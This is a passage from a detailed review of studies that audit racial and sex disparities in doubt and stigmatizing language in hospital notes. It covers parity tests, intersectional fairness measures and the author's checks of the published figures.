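Eleven of the 13 terms are evidentials, the weaker form of doubt language. The other two, "claims" and "believes", express low certainty directly. "Claims" is also the only word this search shares with the Johns Hopkins search, although both teams measured doubt about patients.

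Notes about Black patients had 1.21 times the adjusted odds of containing at least one of the terms (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.28). The published results by race are odds ratios, so calculating a parity ratio requires assuming a rate for one group. If the rate for White patients was 69%, an odds ratio of 1.21 implies 72.9% for Black patients, which fits the overall figure of 71.0%. The parity ratio is then 0.95 for flagged notes and 0.87 for unflagged ones. Both pass the four-fifths threshold, although the gap of about four percentage points is roughly ten times the crude gap at Johns Hopkins, which failed it.

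### What the safeguards rule out

Lee and colleagues used a regression model that can be written, in simplified form, as

log-odds of doubt language = hospital + clinician + patient characteristics + *β* × (patient is Black)

The odds ratio for Black patients is *e* raised to the power *β*, so 1.21 corresponds to a *β* of about 0.19. The model adjusted for patient characteristics (age, sex, language, marital status, insurance and an index of other illnesses), how the patient left the hospital and whether the stay began before the COVID-19 pandemic.

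The clinician term is a random effect, which gives each clinician a separate baseline. Suppose one doctor uses doubt language in 90% of notes and another in 50%, and each does so equally often for Black and White patients. If the first doctor admits 70 Black and 30 White patients, and the second admits 30 Black and 70 White patients, doubt language will appear in the notes of 78% of Black patients and 62% of White patients. This gap arises entirely because the doctors admitted different proportions of Black and White patients. With a baseline for each doctor, the model mainly compares patients who had the same doctor, and the gap disappears.

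This protection is incomplete when clinicians wrote few notes. The median clinician here wrote nine, too few to estimate a personal baseline well, so the model pulls such estimates toward the average. Some of the difference between clinicians can then be counted in the figure for race.

The hospital term is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each of the three hospitals. It matters because the hospitals differed in both wording and patients. "Denies" appeared in 37.9% of the notes at one hospital and 48.4% at another, and Black patients accounted for between 38% and 57% of the notes, depending on the hospital. But wording and patient mix were barely related, so if each hospital had used doubt language equally often for all its patients, the gap would have been only about a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers found similar patterns when they analyzed each hospital separately,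 though the size of the gap varied.

Note length could have been a more serious problem. A quarter of the notes had fewer than 996 words and a quarter had more than 2,345. If clinicians used one doubt word per 1,000 words, scattered at random, a 996-word note would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a 2,345-word note a 90% chance. Longer notes about Black patients could therefore create a gap even if clinicians used doubt words at the same rate for all patients. Lee and colleagues reran the analysis using doubt words as a share of all words, which removes this effect of length. Notes about Black patients still contained doubt words at a higher rate.

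As a last safeguard, the researchers ran a falsification test, which repeats an analysis on an outcome that should show no effect. They chose stop words such as "a" and "the", which carry little meaning alone. If clinicians wrote about Black patients in fuller prose, or relied less on lists and templates, stop words would probably be more common in those notes too. The researchers found no association between race and stop word use.

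That result makes a general difference in style unlikely, but the notes could still differ in subject matter. A paragraph about a patient's account of pain is likely to use "reports" more often than an equally long paragraph about a scan, even if both use "the" about equally often. Clinicians may also ask some patients more questions, and each question about cocaine, alcohol or missed pills can add a "denies" to the note. If clinicians ask Black patients such questions more often, the gap could reflect suspicion in the questions rather than in the choice of verb. A count of verbs cannot distinguish these possibilities, although either would be worth knowing about.

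The gap was about the same in intensive care (an odds ratio of 1.22), and the researchers found no sign that it depended on the patient's sex. For evidentials alone, they report an odds ratio of 1.41, which is hard to reconcile with 1.21 for all the terms together. At most 517 of the 39,023 flagged notes contained "claims" or "believes", so nearly all of them contained an evidential, and the two odds ratios should be almost equal. Perhaps the two models differed in some other way, or one of the figures is wrong.

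### Earlier audits, and a later one with the opposite gap

Two studies published in January 2022 had already found racial gaps in hospital notes using lists of more openly negative words. In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou searched 48,651 admission notes from one academic medical center for terms that guidelines on diabetes, addiction and pain advise against, and found them in 2.5% of the notes. After adjustment, the probability that a note contained such a term was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients (confidence interval 0.15 to 1.18), a gap equal to about a quarter of the overall rate.

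Himmelstein and colleagues' falsification test was better suited to ruling out a difference in subject matter. They replaced the stigmatizing terms with the neutral alternatives that the same sources recommend, and found no racial pattern. If clinicians simply had more to say about addiction or blood sugar when the patient was Black, the neutral terms should also have been more common in Black patients' notes. The gap in stigmatizing language also appeared within each of the three conditions, at 2.11 points among patients with diabetes, 2.16 among those with a substance use disorder and 1.00 among those with chronic pain. Differences in how often the groups had these conditions therefore cannot explain all of the gap.

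The racial gap was much larger in *Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022), the Chicago study that reported the adjusted odds ratio of 2.54 cited by Barcelona and colleagues. Its trained model flagged at least one note for 1,264 of 11,192 Black patients (11.3%) and 216 of 5,479 White patients (3.9%), a difference of 7.4 percentage points. The parity ratio for patients is 0.35, lower than the 0.66 at Johns Hopkins. When Sun and colleagues excluded patients with diagnoses related to delirium, substance use or mental health, the adjusted odds ratio rose to 2.88, so these conditions do not seem to account for the gap.

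A more recent audit found the opposite order. In *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 15.0 million notes from New York City's public hospitals and clinics for nine terms, including "combative", "belligerent" and "difficult patient". They found at least one of the terms in the records of 4.7% of White patients, 4.1% of Black patients and 2.1% of Hispanic patients. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.87, which passes the four-fifths threshold, while the ratio of the Hispanic rate to the White rate is 0.45, which fails it. Adjusting for homelessness, addiction, other illnesses and the number of visits did not change the order.

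The choice of words may explain part of this reversal. The New York list contains no form of "refuse", "adherent" or "compliant", and "refused" was the most common descriptor in Chicago. But Himmelstein and colleagues found "belligerent", which is on the New York list, more often in notes about Black patients. Another possible explanation is that the public system serves mostly people with low incomes, so its White patients may differ from those at an academic medical center. Because the studies differ in words, patients and hospitals, they can't show which difference produced the reversal. Together, they show that a gap in one city's records is weak evidence about the records in another.

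### The clinician, the profession and the specialty

Himmelstein and colleagues concluded that stigmatizing language was not isolated to a few physicians. They based this on an intraclass correlation (the share of all variation that comes from differences between clinicians) of 0.00 after rounding. If a few clinicians had written most of the stigmatizing notes, a hospital could have dealt with the problem by talking to them.

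Clinicians could differ substantially in how often their notes were flagged and still produce an intraclass correlation of 0.00. When only 2.5% of notes are flagged, most of the variation is between individual notes, whoever wrote them. If clinicians' rates varied around 2.5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so that many were near 1.5% and many near 3.5%, the intraclass correlation would be about 0.004, which rounds to 0.00. Differences between clinicians could therefore have been larger than the racial gap of 0.67 points. The result does make it unlikely that a handful of clinicians wrote most of the flagged notes.

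*Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, the study of intensive-care notes from Boston, found that stigmatizing labels and doubt markers both clustered much more by patient than by clinician. For two patients chosen at random, the higher rate of stigmatizing labels was typically about 7 times the lower. The researchers take the clustering by patient as evidence that staff share stereotypes, but the same pattern would appear if staff copied one another's notes, or if a few patients really did argue with everyone who treated them.

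In the same records, social workers used doubt markers at 5.27 times the rate of physicians, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants used them at 0.04 times that rate. In New York, social workers, counselors and psychologists also had the highest rate, at 1.7% of their notes, and Gogia and colleagues point out that these staff mostly see patients with behavioral health needs. An audit that pools all professions will therefore partly measure which patients get referred to a social worker, a problem that is mostly avoided by limiting the audit to admission notes.

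Clinical specialty can matter more than race or sex. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed a method called G-AUDIT to find features of a dataset that a trained model might exploit as shortcuts. For each feature, such as race or specialty, the method calculates two quantities. Utility measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the correct label:

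utility = H(label) − H(label | feature)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half the passages in every specialty are stigmatizing, knowing the specialty doesn't help predict the label, so its utility is zero. If the share is 90% in surgery and 10% in pediatrics, its utility is high. (The published measure also corrects for chance.) The second quantity, detectability, measures how well a model can recover the feature from the text. A feature with high utility and high detectability is a likely shortcut.

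Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to three groups of passages from Johns Hopkins, 5,201 labelled passages in all. Specialty had a higher utility than race or sex for passages about whether patients follow medical advice and for passages about appearance and demeanor. All three features had low utility for passages about credibility, which include words such as "claims" and "insists".

The result for the first two groups complicates a parity check by race, because patients differ by specialty. All the obstetrics patients in this dataset were female, and about 95% of the pediatrics patients were Black. An unusually high or low rate of stigmatizing passages in pediatricians' notes would affect the rate for Black patients far more than the rate for White patients. Testing conditional parity within each specialty would avoid this problem, but pediatrics would have very few White patients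 to compare.

Every passage in the analysis already contained a keyword, and the label records whether the keyword was stigmatizing in context. Specialty helped predict whether "refused" was a criticism, but the analysis does not measure how often surgeons or pediatricians write the word.

Lee and colleagues did not list specialty among their adjustments. Of their notes, 62% followed admission from the emergency department and 38% followed obstetric or elective admission. The baseline for each clinician should account for much of the difference between these two routes, because most clinicians work in a single specialty. The low utility for credibility passages is also mildly reassuring, since these are the closest of the three groups of passages to doubt language.

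### More blame and more praise in birth notes

Clinicians may write more about some patients, which would make both criticism and praise more common in those patients' records. Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, looked for both in 206,248 notes about 18,646 patients who gave birth at two hospitals in the northeastern United States. A trained model assigned sentences to four stigmatizing categories and two positive ones. The researchers then recorded which categories appeared anywhere in each patient's notes.

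| Share of patients with the language | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any stigmatizing language | 46.7% | 54.9% | 49.7% | 45.4% |
| Marginalized identity | 5.2% | 11.9% | 10.6% | 3.9% |
| "Difficult patient" | 28.5% | 33.0% | 27.8% | 28.4% |
| Any positive language | 58.6% | 65.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Power or privilege | 13.1% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 9.4% |

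After adjustment for age, marital status, insurance and language, Black patients had 1.22 times the odds of stigmatizing language and 1.18 times the odds of positive language compared with White patients. The study's other odds ratio for stigmatizing language, 1.25, is for stays of less than three days. Hulchafo and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have overcorrected for their own bias by adding praise, though they say there is no direct evidence of this in health care.

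A simpler explanation is that Black patients' records contained more text. The average patient had 11 notes, and one sentence in any of them was enough to flag the patient. The researchers split patients by length of stay and found a similar gap in both halves, but two patients with equally long stays can still have records of very different lengths. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they did not count flagged sentences relative to the number of words. They also had no data on which clinician wrote each note or which of the two hospitals it came from.

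However, extra text cannot explain the whole pattern, because it should raise the rate of every category to some extent. Black and White patients had almost the same rate of power or privilege language, such as a remark that the baby's father works for a prominent company. The rate of marginalized-identity language, which includes mentions of drug use and descriptions of a patient as unmarried and unemployed, was more than twice as high for Black patients. Adjustment removed much of this gap, lowering the odds ratio from 2.48 to 1.25, but the variables held constant included marital status and insurance, which are close to what the category describes.

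The parity results also depend on the category of language, so an audit that reports a single total would miss two gaps. For any stigmatizing language, the ratio between White and Black patients is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths threshold, but for marginalized-identity language it is 0.43, which fails. Hispanic and White patients have similar rates of positive language overall, but the rate of power or privilege language for Hispanic patients is only a little over half the rate for White patients.

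All these rates are also uncertain because the researchers had to estimate race or ethnicity from names and home addresses for the 45% of patients whose hospitals had not recorded it. The method performed well in an earlier test, but random errors would usually make groups look more alike than they are.

The model found language questioning a patient's credibility in the records of only 16 of the 18,646 patients. Ten were Hispanic, four were White and two were Black, which is too few for any comparison. In Pennsylvania, 71% of admission notes were counted as containing doubt. Birth notes in the Northeast are unlikely to differ that much from those notes, and the two teams counted different things. Hulchafo and colleagues looked for sentences that express skepticism, such as one saying that the writer was unsure whether the patient was telling the truth. They cite a sentence in which the patient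 "endorses numbness" as an example of positive language because it conveys the patient's viewpoint, whereas the Pennsylvania team counted "endorses" as doubt.

### How the word list changes the rate

Researchers have no standard list of stigmatizing terms. Barcelona and colleagues found that studies had drawn their definitions from interviews, earlier literature, expert panels and the notes themselves. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* compares four published lists, which range from 53 to 185 terms once positive and diabetes-specific terms are removed. Together they contain 321 different terms, of which 276 (86%) appear in only one list. Only three appear in all four: "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent".

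The comparison did not apply the lists to any notes, but published counts from the two studies of admission notes show how much the choice can matter:

| Admission notes | Words counted | Share of notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | All 13 terms | 71.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | "Denies" alone | 42.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | "Claims" and "believes" | 0.7% to 0.9% |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Their published result | 2.5% |
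| Himmelstein and colleagues | The three terms on all four lists | At most 0.7% |

The figures for combinations of words are ranges or upper limits because one note can contain several of the words. Whether the Pennsylvania notes pass the parity test depends on which words are counted. The ratio is about 0.95 with all 13 terms but about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold, with only "claims" and "believes". Lee and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 1.27 for those two words.

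Even a published word list may not show exactly what a study counted. Himmelstein and colleagues list "failure" as a stigmatizing word and report 25,899 uses of it, presumably often in phrases such as "heart failure". If that word alone had been enough to flag a note, the 1,197 flagged notes would have to contain it more than 21 times each on average. The rule behind the 2.5% must therefore have been narrower than the published list.

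Checking each word's context can change the racial gap as well as the overall rate. Tabaie, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched the records of 9,302 women who gave birth at two hospitals in Washington, DC. A keyword search flagged 851 of them. The researchers then trained a classifier to keep only sentences that described the patient negatively, which left 444.

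| Patients flagged | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| By keywords | 513 | 172 | 166 |
| After the context check | 313 | 45 | 86 |

The context check kept 61% of the flagged Black patients but only 26% of the flagged White patients. This multiplied the ratio of the White rate to the Black rate by 0.43, regardless of the size of the two groups. If the keywords had flagged equal shares of Black and White patients, the corrected ratio would have been 0.43, well below the four-fifths threshold.

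Human readers have produced a smaller difference in the same direction. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* uses a dataset of 5,043 sentences from Boston discharge summaries, all containing a potentially stigmatizing keyword. Annotators judged 71.5% of the sentences about Black patients to be stigmatizing, compared with 63.7% of those about White patients. Plain word lists may therefore understate the gap between the two groups, because a larger share of the sentences they flag for White patients are false alarms. Alternatively, the annotators or the classifier in Washington may have been more likely to treat the same wording as criticism when the patient was Black. Relabelling the sentences with every clue to race removed would help to settle this.

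### Are "denies" and "reports" biased?

Most of the flagged language in Pennsylvania consists of words that many clinicians regard as neutral, so the meaning of the 71.0% depends on whether those clinicians are right. The best argument for treating the words as convention is that they show where a statement came from. "Denies chest pain" records that the clinician asked and the patient said no, whereas "no chest pain" could also mean that nobody asked. "Reports" similarly separates what the patient said from what the clinician observed, which can matter if a test later contradicts the patient's account.

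Some medical educators recommend evidentials such as "reports". *Challenging the Hidden Curriculum through Problem Based Learning*, an article on writing cases for medical students, objects to "complains" because it suggests peevishness, and recommends "reports" as much more objective. Beach and colleagues left evidentials out of their search for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many clinicians would find it hard to write a history without these words, and that it remains unclear whether the words reflect the writer's doubt or create doubt in later readers.

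The case for bias depends partly on how the words sound to people outside medicine. Axios' *Language in medical records may be due for an update* (2022) describes a British analysis that criticized "the patient denies". One patient quoted there objected, "I did not deny these things. I said I didn't feel them." Even a neutral-sounding word can do harm if clinicians attach it to some patients' statements and present those of other patients as fact. Lee and colleagues found that most of the individual terms, including the conventional ones, had higher odds of appearing in Black patients' notes, although these word-by-word comparisons did not adjust for differences between patients.

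A clinician who sees "denies" in 42% of notes is unlikely to read much into it. But custom alone cannot explain a racial gap, and the checks on clinicians, hospitals, note length and style make several other innocent explanations less likely. The remaining explanations include clinicians doubting patients of one race more than another, asking them different questions, and giving more or less of the note to their accounts.

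Reading a sample of the notes would help to separate these explanations. A reviewer could mark every statement that came from the patient and count how many the clinician attributed with a word like "reports" and how many the clinician wrote as plain fact. If the attributed share was the same for Black and White patients, the gap would come from how much of the patient's account the notes contain. If that share was higher for Black patients, clinicians would be presenting Black patients' statements as fact less often, which is much closer to what testimonial injustice means.

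## Intensive-care notes from Boston: no violation by race or sex, many by both together

Unlike the audits described so far, *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records* was explicitly designed to test demographic parity. Andrews and colleagues, who presented it at a 2023 workshop on clinical language processing in Toronto, applied the criterion to intensive-care notes from Boston and found no violation by race or by sex. They then used two other tests to compare groups defined by both race and sex, and found violations in most comparisons. They concluded that medical researchers should stop relying on single-attribute checks to detect injustice.

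### From words to flagged patients

The notes come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, covering 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, the published description, reports that it includes 38,597 adults, with a median age of 65.8, and 7,870 newborns.

Andrews and colleagues kept patients recorded as White, Black, Asian or Latino. They removed patients whose race was unknown, mixed or "other", along with 38 Middle Eastern and 9 Caribbean patients, who were too few to compare. They also removed babies with no diagnosis except "newborn". The remaining eight groups ranged from 512 Asian women to 20,317 White men. The groups add up to 43,184, but the paper puts the total at 32,864 patients, probably because the researchers combined records by patient and diagnosis, so someone admitted for two conditions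 would count twice.

The detector was a word list with four categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Evidential | "complains", "says", "tells me" |
| Judgment | "apparently", "claims", "insists" |
| Negative | "combative", "defensive", "exaggerate" |
| Stigmatizing | "user", "faking", "cheat" |

The evidential and judgment words, both types of doubt language, came from a 2021 study led by Mary Catherine Beach. The stigmatizing words came from Himmelstein and colleagues, whose list includes "failure". The search ignored context, so mentions of heart or kidney failure may be one reason stigmatizing words were by far the most common category in every group.

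In each category, a patient's score was the number of listed words per record, and the researchers flagged patients who scored above a tenth of the highest score. For example, if the highest score for evidential words was 3, the threshold would be 0.3, and a patient with 12 such words in 60 records (a score of 0.2) would not be flagged. The threshold for everyone therefore depends on one patient's score. If that score had been 6, the threshold would have doubled, and many of the flagged patients would not have been flagged, even though their own notes were the same.

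Dividing by the number of records was meant to make patients comparable however long they stayed. It stops long stays from automatically producing high scores, but it can make patients with short stays more likely to be flagged. Suppose each record has a 10% chance of containing one listed word, and a patient is flagged when the score exceeds 0.3. A patient with a single record has a 10% chance of being flagged, because one word gives a score of 1. A patient with 20 records needs at least seven words, which happens about 0.2% of the time. A group with shorter stays could therefore have a higher flagged rate even if clinicians wrote about everyone in the same way.

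### Three tests and their tolerances

For demographic parity, Andrews and colleagues required the ratio between two groups' rates to exceed 0.8, the four-fifths threshold:

P(Y = 1 | group a) / P(Y = 1 | group b) > 0.8

They ran this test by sex alone and by race alone. They define Y only as "the outcome", so it is unclear whether Y = 1 means that a patient was flagged or not flagged. The Johns Hopkins notes passed under only one of these two meanings.

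For groups defined by race and sex together, they used differential fairness. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proposed this measure, which limits the ratio between any two groups in both directions:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group i) / P(outcome | group j) ≤ e^ε

The tolerance is ε (epsilon). If ε is 0, the rates must be identical, and larger values allow larger gaps. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023), which Lu Cheng of the Boston study co-wrote, describes the measure as an extension of the 80% rule that replaces the fixed threshold with a sliding scale and protects groups of any size equally.

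The limit applies to every possible outcome, so both the flagged and unflagged rates have to satisfy it, and nobody has to decide which outcome is the good one. The Johns Hopkins notes had ratios of 0.66 and 0.996. The first ratio would determine the result, and the notes would pass only if ε were at least 0.42.

Andrews and colleagues set ε at 0.01, which allows ratios between 0.990 and 1.010. If clinicians' notes led to flags for 20% of one group, every other group's rate would have to be between 19.8% and 20.2%. The four-fifths threshold corresponds to a much looser ε of 0.2231. The invented notes at the start, with flagged rates of 18% and 15%, would pass the four-fifths test but fail the 0.01 test.

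The researchers also name a linear regression as the "mechanism" that produces the outcomes, but they don't explain what it predicts. The test doesn't need a regression, since Foulds and colleagues give a version that works directly from the number of people with each outcome in each group.

The other intersectional test was subgroup fairness, from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. It compares each group with the whole population and multiplies the gap by the group's size:

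(group's share of all patients) × |overall flagged rate − group's flagged rate| ≤ γ

Here γ (gamma) is the tolerance. Black women were 5.8% of the Boston patients and White men were 47%. If the overall flagged rate were 20%, with 30% for Black women and 18% for White men, the result would be 0.0058 for Black women and 0.0094 for White men. A gap of two points in the large group would therefore produce a larger result than a gap of ten points in the small one.

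Kearns and colleagues included the weight because a rate based on few people is unreliable. Foulds and colleagues object that the weight gives the least protection to minorities, who need it most. Asian women were 1.2% of the Boston patients, so their result could not exceed 0.012, even if every one of them was flagged and nobody else was.

Andrews and colleagues set γ at 95% of the largest result in each word category. The largest result always exceeds 95% of itself, so each category was certain to contain at least one violation unless all the rates were identical.

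### Which groups fared worst

Using demographic parity, the researchers found "little to no disparate treatment" by sex or race in any of the four word categories. The groups still differed somewhat. Women fared worse than men for evidential, judgment and stigmatizing words, but better for negative words. Black patients fared worst for judgment and stigmatizing words, and Latino patients for evidential and negative words. Asian patients fared best in all four categories.

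Eight groups form 28 pairs, so four word categories give 112 comparisons. Of these, 110 violated differential fairness. The exceptions included the comparison of Asian men with Asian women for evidential and judgment words. Subgroup fairness failed in 69 of the 112, although its formula compares each group with the whole population and would normally give only 32 results. The researchers must have compared pairs of groups in a way the formula does not describe.

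The tests disagreed about who was treated worst:

| Test | Evidential | Judgment | Negative | Stigmatizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential fairness, all patients | White patients | White patients | White patients | White patients |
| Differential fairness, samples of 500 | Latina women | Black women | Black women | Latino men |
| Subgroup fairness, all patients | Latina women | Black men | Latino men | Black women |

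In the full data, differential fairness ranked White men and women as the worst treated, followed by Black women. Andrews and colleagues suggest that White patients came out worst because the database has so many more of their records. This explanation is odd because the test compares rates, which should not rise with the size of a group. To remove the difference in group size, they repeated the test with 500 randomly chosen records from each group, and White patients were no longer the worst treated in any category. Asian men did best in both versions.

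The appendix allows a partial check. It gives the sum of all patients' scores for each group and category, and dividing by the number of patients gives the average score. Here it is as words per 100 records:

| Group | Evidential | Judgment | Negative | Stigmatizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 7.3 | 4.1 | 0.24 | 35.1 |
| Black women | 8.8 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 36.2 |
| Latina women | 10.5 | 3.8 | 0.24 | 31.9 |
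| Asian women | 8.0 | 3.8 | 0.08 | 29.5 |
| White men | 6.5 | 3.9 | 0.43 | 34.9 |
| Black men | 7.7 | 4.6 | 0.40 | 35.5 |
| Latino men | 8.2 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 34.0 |
| Asian men | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.22 | 29.1 |

These are averages, not flagged rates, so they cannot confirm any finding about parity. But in each category, the group with the highest average also fared worst under subgroup fairness. White patients do not have the highest average in any category, which is another reason to distrust the first row of the previous table.

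Some of the gaps are large, such as the one between Latina women and Asian men for evidential words, but others are tiny. Black men's and Black women's notes differ on average by about one judgment word per 1,000 records, so it means little that Black men ranked worst on one test and Black women on another. The researchers did not test whether chance could explain such differences, and they list significance testing as future work.

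### The argument against single-attribute checks

Andrews and colleagues consider what these results mean for a Black man who tells a hospital that clinicians disparaged him in his records. If the hospital has checked race alone and sex alone and found parity, it will have no evidence to support him, and it may take that as evidence that he is wrong. The researchers argue that these checks could not have found such discrimination.

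An example from Kearns and colleagues shows that this can happen. A hypothetical detector is applied to equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and it flags every Black man and every White woman but nobody else. It flags half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black patients and half of the White patients, so there is perfect parity by sex and by race when each is checked separately, even though the flagged rate is 100% in two of the four groups and zero in the other two.

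The reverse cannot happen with differential fairness. Foulds and colleagues proved that if a given ε holds for groups defined by several attributes, it also holds for each attribute alone. This is because the rate for all women, for example, is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, White women and so on, so it must lie between the highest and lowest of them. In their example of university admissions, the smallest ε that the data satisfy is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for the two together. An intersectional check can therefore replace separate checks with the same tolerance, but not vice versa. It is less clear whether the Boston results are a case of this, because the tolerances were not the same.

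The researchers' other objection, that parity can hold while clinicians treat every group badly, also applies to intersectional tests. They think a fair record contains no unjust words at all, and they relaxed this to the 10% rule only because a listed word can be harmless in context. Andrews and colleagues add that justice may sometimes require unequal rates, when a group deserves better treatment now to make up for worse treatment in the past. That argument fits college admissions better than medical notes, because it is hard to see how disparaging other patients more often would compensate anyone.

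Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, differential fairness, cannot show whether discrimination caused a gap. When another factor may explain the gap, such as the department students apply to, they propose testing differential fairness separately at each level of that factor, a form of conditional parity. Andrews and colleagues did not test separately by diagnosis or type of note.

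### A graph of causes

Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva (2024), in *See Me and Believe Me*, used the same database to study which attributes lead to unjust wording, and through which kinds of words. They added age as an attribute and changed the threshold for flagging a patient to a tenth of the 90th percentile (the score that only one patient in ten exceeds), so that a single extreme patient could no longer set it. They counted a patient above the threshold in any category as experiencing testimonial injustice.

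They also added word stems and five synonyms for each listed word, which changed what the detector measured. Negative words had been the rarest category in 2023, but with the longer list they outnumbered stigmatizing words. The original list of negative words includes "non", which may account for some of the increase.

The researchers reduced each attribute to a yes or no: whether the patient was female, whether the patient was Black or Latino, and whether the patient was a child (15 or under) or a senior (65 or over). They then used Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm that looks for causes in data without an experiment. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if a statistical test finds no clear relationship between the two, either on their own or with other variables held constant. Finally, it works out which way the remaining links could point and marks where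 there might be a hidden common cause.

The number of links kept in the graph depends on a significance level, α (alpha), which researchers usually set at 0.05. A higher value keeps weaker links. Race was connected to the rest of the graph at 0.01. Sex was connected only when the researchers raised α to 0.12, and age only at 0.57. At 0.57, a single test would keep a link between two unrelated variables 57% of the time.

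The researchers thought they had too little data to detect the weaker links, so they artificially doubled the dataset and found similar graphs at lower levels of α. If they doubled it by copying records, the improvement was guaranteed, because copying every record can lower a p-value from 0.12 to about 0.03 without adding any information about patients.

The link with race is the best supported result. It is unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared even though the database has far fewer Black and Latino patients than White ones. But the graph is weaker evidence about causes than it appears. The researchers required in advance that nothing in the graph could cause race, sex or age, which is reasonable, and that testimonial injustice could not cause anything else in the graph. The arrows from the word categories to testimonial injustice are true by definition, because the researchers defined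 testimonial injustice by counting those words.

An arrow from race to stigmatizing words also covers every way race could be related to them, including clinicians' prejudice and differences in diagnosis. Beach and colleagues could hold some diagnoses constant in their study of Johns Hopkins notes, but this graph includes none. The Boston paper notes that a patient's condition may strongly affect how doctors see the patient.

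The arrows also don't show that race and sex have an additional effect in combination. If being Black added two judgment words to a patient's notes and being a woman added one, Black women's notes would have three extra words without any combined effect, and the graph would still have an arrow from each attribute. The researchers did show that merging the attributes loses information. When they replaced the three attributes with a single variable for anyone marginalized in any way, judgment and stigmatizing words no longer appeared in the graph.

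A revised version from 2026 reports different links:

| Attribute | Words linked to it in 2024 | Words linked to it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Evidential, judgment, stigmatizing | Judgment, stigmatizing |
| Sex | Judgment | Negative |
| Age | Judgment (weakly) | Evidential, judgment |

Both versions report the same word counts for every group, so the changes must come from the analysis, not new notes. Both link race to judgment words and stigmatizing words, and age to judgment words, but no other links appear in both.

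The age results have a more basic problem. MIMIC-III contains only newborns and people aged 16 or over, so every "child" in the study should be a newborn. The researchers list 7,751 children, almost the number of newborns in the whole database, even though they had removed newborns with no other diagnosis. Children make up 16% to 20% of each of the eight groups defined by race and sex. Notes about White girls contain an average of 102 evidential words such as "denies" and "reports", compared with 97 for White women under 65 and 103 for older White women. Parents do report things about their babies, but probably less often than adult patients report things about themselves. The simplest explanation is that many ages were matched to the wrong patients, in which case the graph cannot show how age affects the wording.

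### Rewriting the notes

The 2026 version also tests whether different wording would change how readers see a patient. Andrews and colleagues edited excerpts from the notes in two ways, by applying a fixed list of replacements and by having a language model rewrite the excerpts in context. Medical experts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then assessed the patients.

With the fixed replacements, the experts blamed patients less and their medical care more. With the language model's edits, they shifted blame from medical care toward causes the notes did not support. Both kinds of edits made the experts and Gemini treat cases as more urgent, but neither changed how much Gemini blamed the patients.

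The experts' diagnoses also changed, for one patient after the fixed replacements and for three after the language model's edits. One diagnosis went from a urinary tract infection to a stroke, and another from pneumonia to high blood pressure. A few milder words are unlikely to have caused such changes. The experts often disagreed about the same patient, and at least one comparison involved only two people, one reading the original and the other the edited version. Differences between readers could therefore explain much of the apparent effect.

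Some of the replacements also changed the facts. The list turns "claims chest pain" into "is experiencing chest pain", so the next doctor can no longer tell that the statement came from the patient. It also replaces "refuse" with "discussed alternatives to", so a surgeon reading the note might not realize that a patient had refused surgery.

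## Does checking race and sex together find what separate checks miss?

Simple arithmetic shows that checking race and sex together can find disparities that separate checks miss. But the Boston intensive-care study is weak evidence that this happens in medical records, because Andrews and colleagues also changed the tolerance when they combined race with sex, and apparently changed what they were comparing. The few studies that directly tested whether race and sex interact in clinicians' wording have found little evidence of an interaction in doubt language after adjustment.

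### How equal rates by race and by sex can hide a gap

Suppose a detector flags these shares of the patients in four groups of equal size:

| Flagged rate | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| White | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Both races | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Each race and each sex has a rate of 15%, so separate checks by race and by sex both show exact parity. Yet the rate for Black women is twice that for White women, and the rate for White men is twice that for Black men. The example from Kearns and colleagues, with rates of 100% and 0%, is the most extreme version of this pattern.

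The gap doesn't show in the totals because they are averages, and 20% and 10% have the same average as 25% and 5%, or 15% and 15%. Parity by race and by sex therefore doesn't guarantee parity across the four groups. Foulds and colleagues proved that parity across the four groups does guarantee parity by race and by sex.

Separate checks by race and sex can miss a gap in one subgroup only if another gap offsets it, and the offset may have to be very large. The Boston data contain 2,522 Black women and 2,041 Black men. Suppose the detector flagged 20% of the Black women and 10% of everyone else. The rate for all women would be 11.3%, so the check by sex would pass the four-fifths threshold with a ratio of 0.88. But the rate for all Black patients would be 15.5%, so the check by race would fail with a ratio of 0.64. For the check by race to pass, the rate for Black men would have to be about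 3.2% or lower, less than a third of the rate for White men. A doubled rate for Black women would therefore pass both checks only if clinicians also wrote far more favourably about Black men than about White men.

A separate check can also point in the wrong direction. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with invented university admissions, adapted from real data on treatments for kidney stones:

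| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
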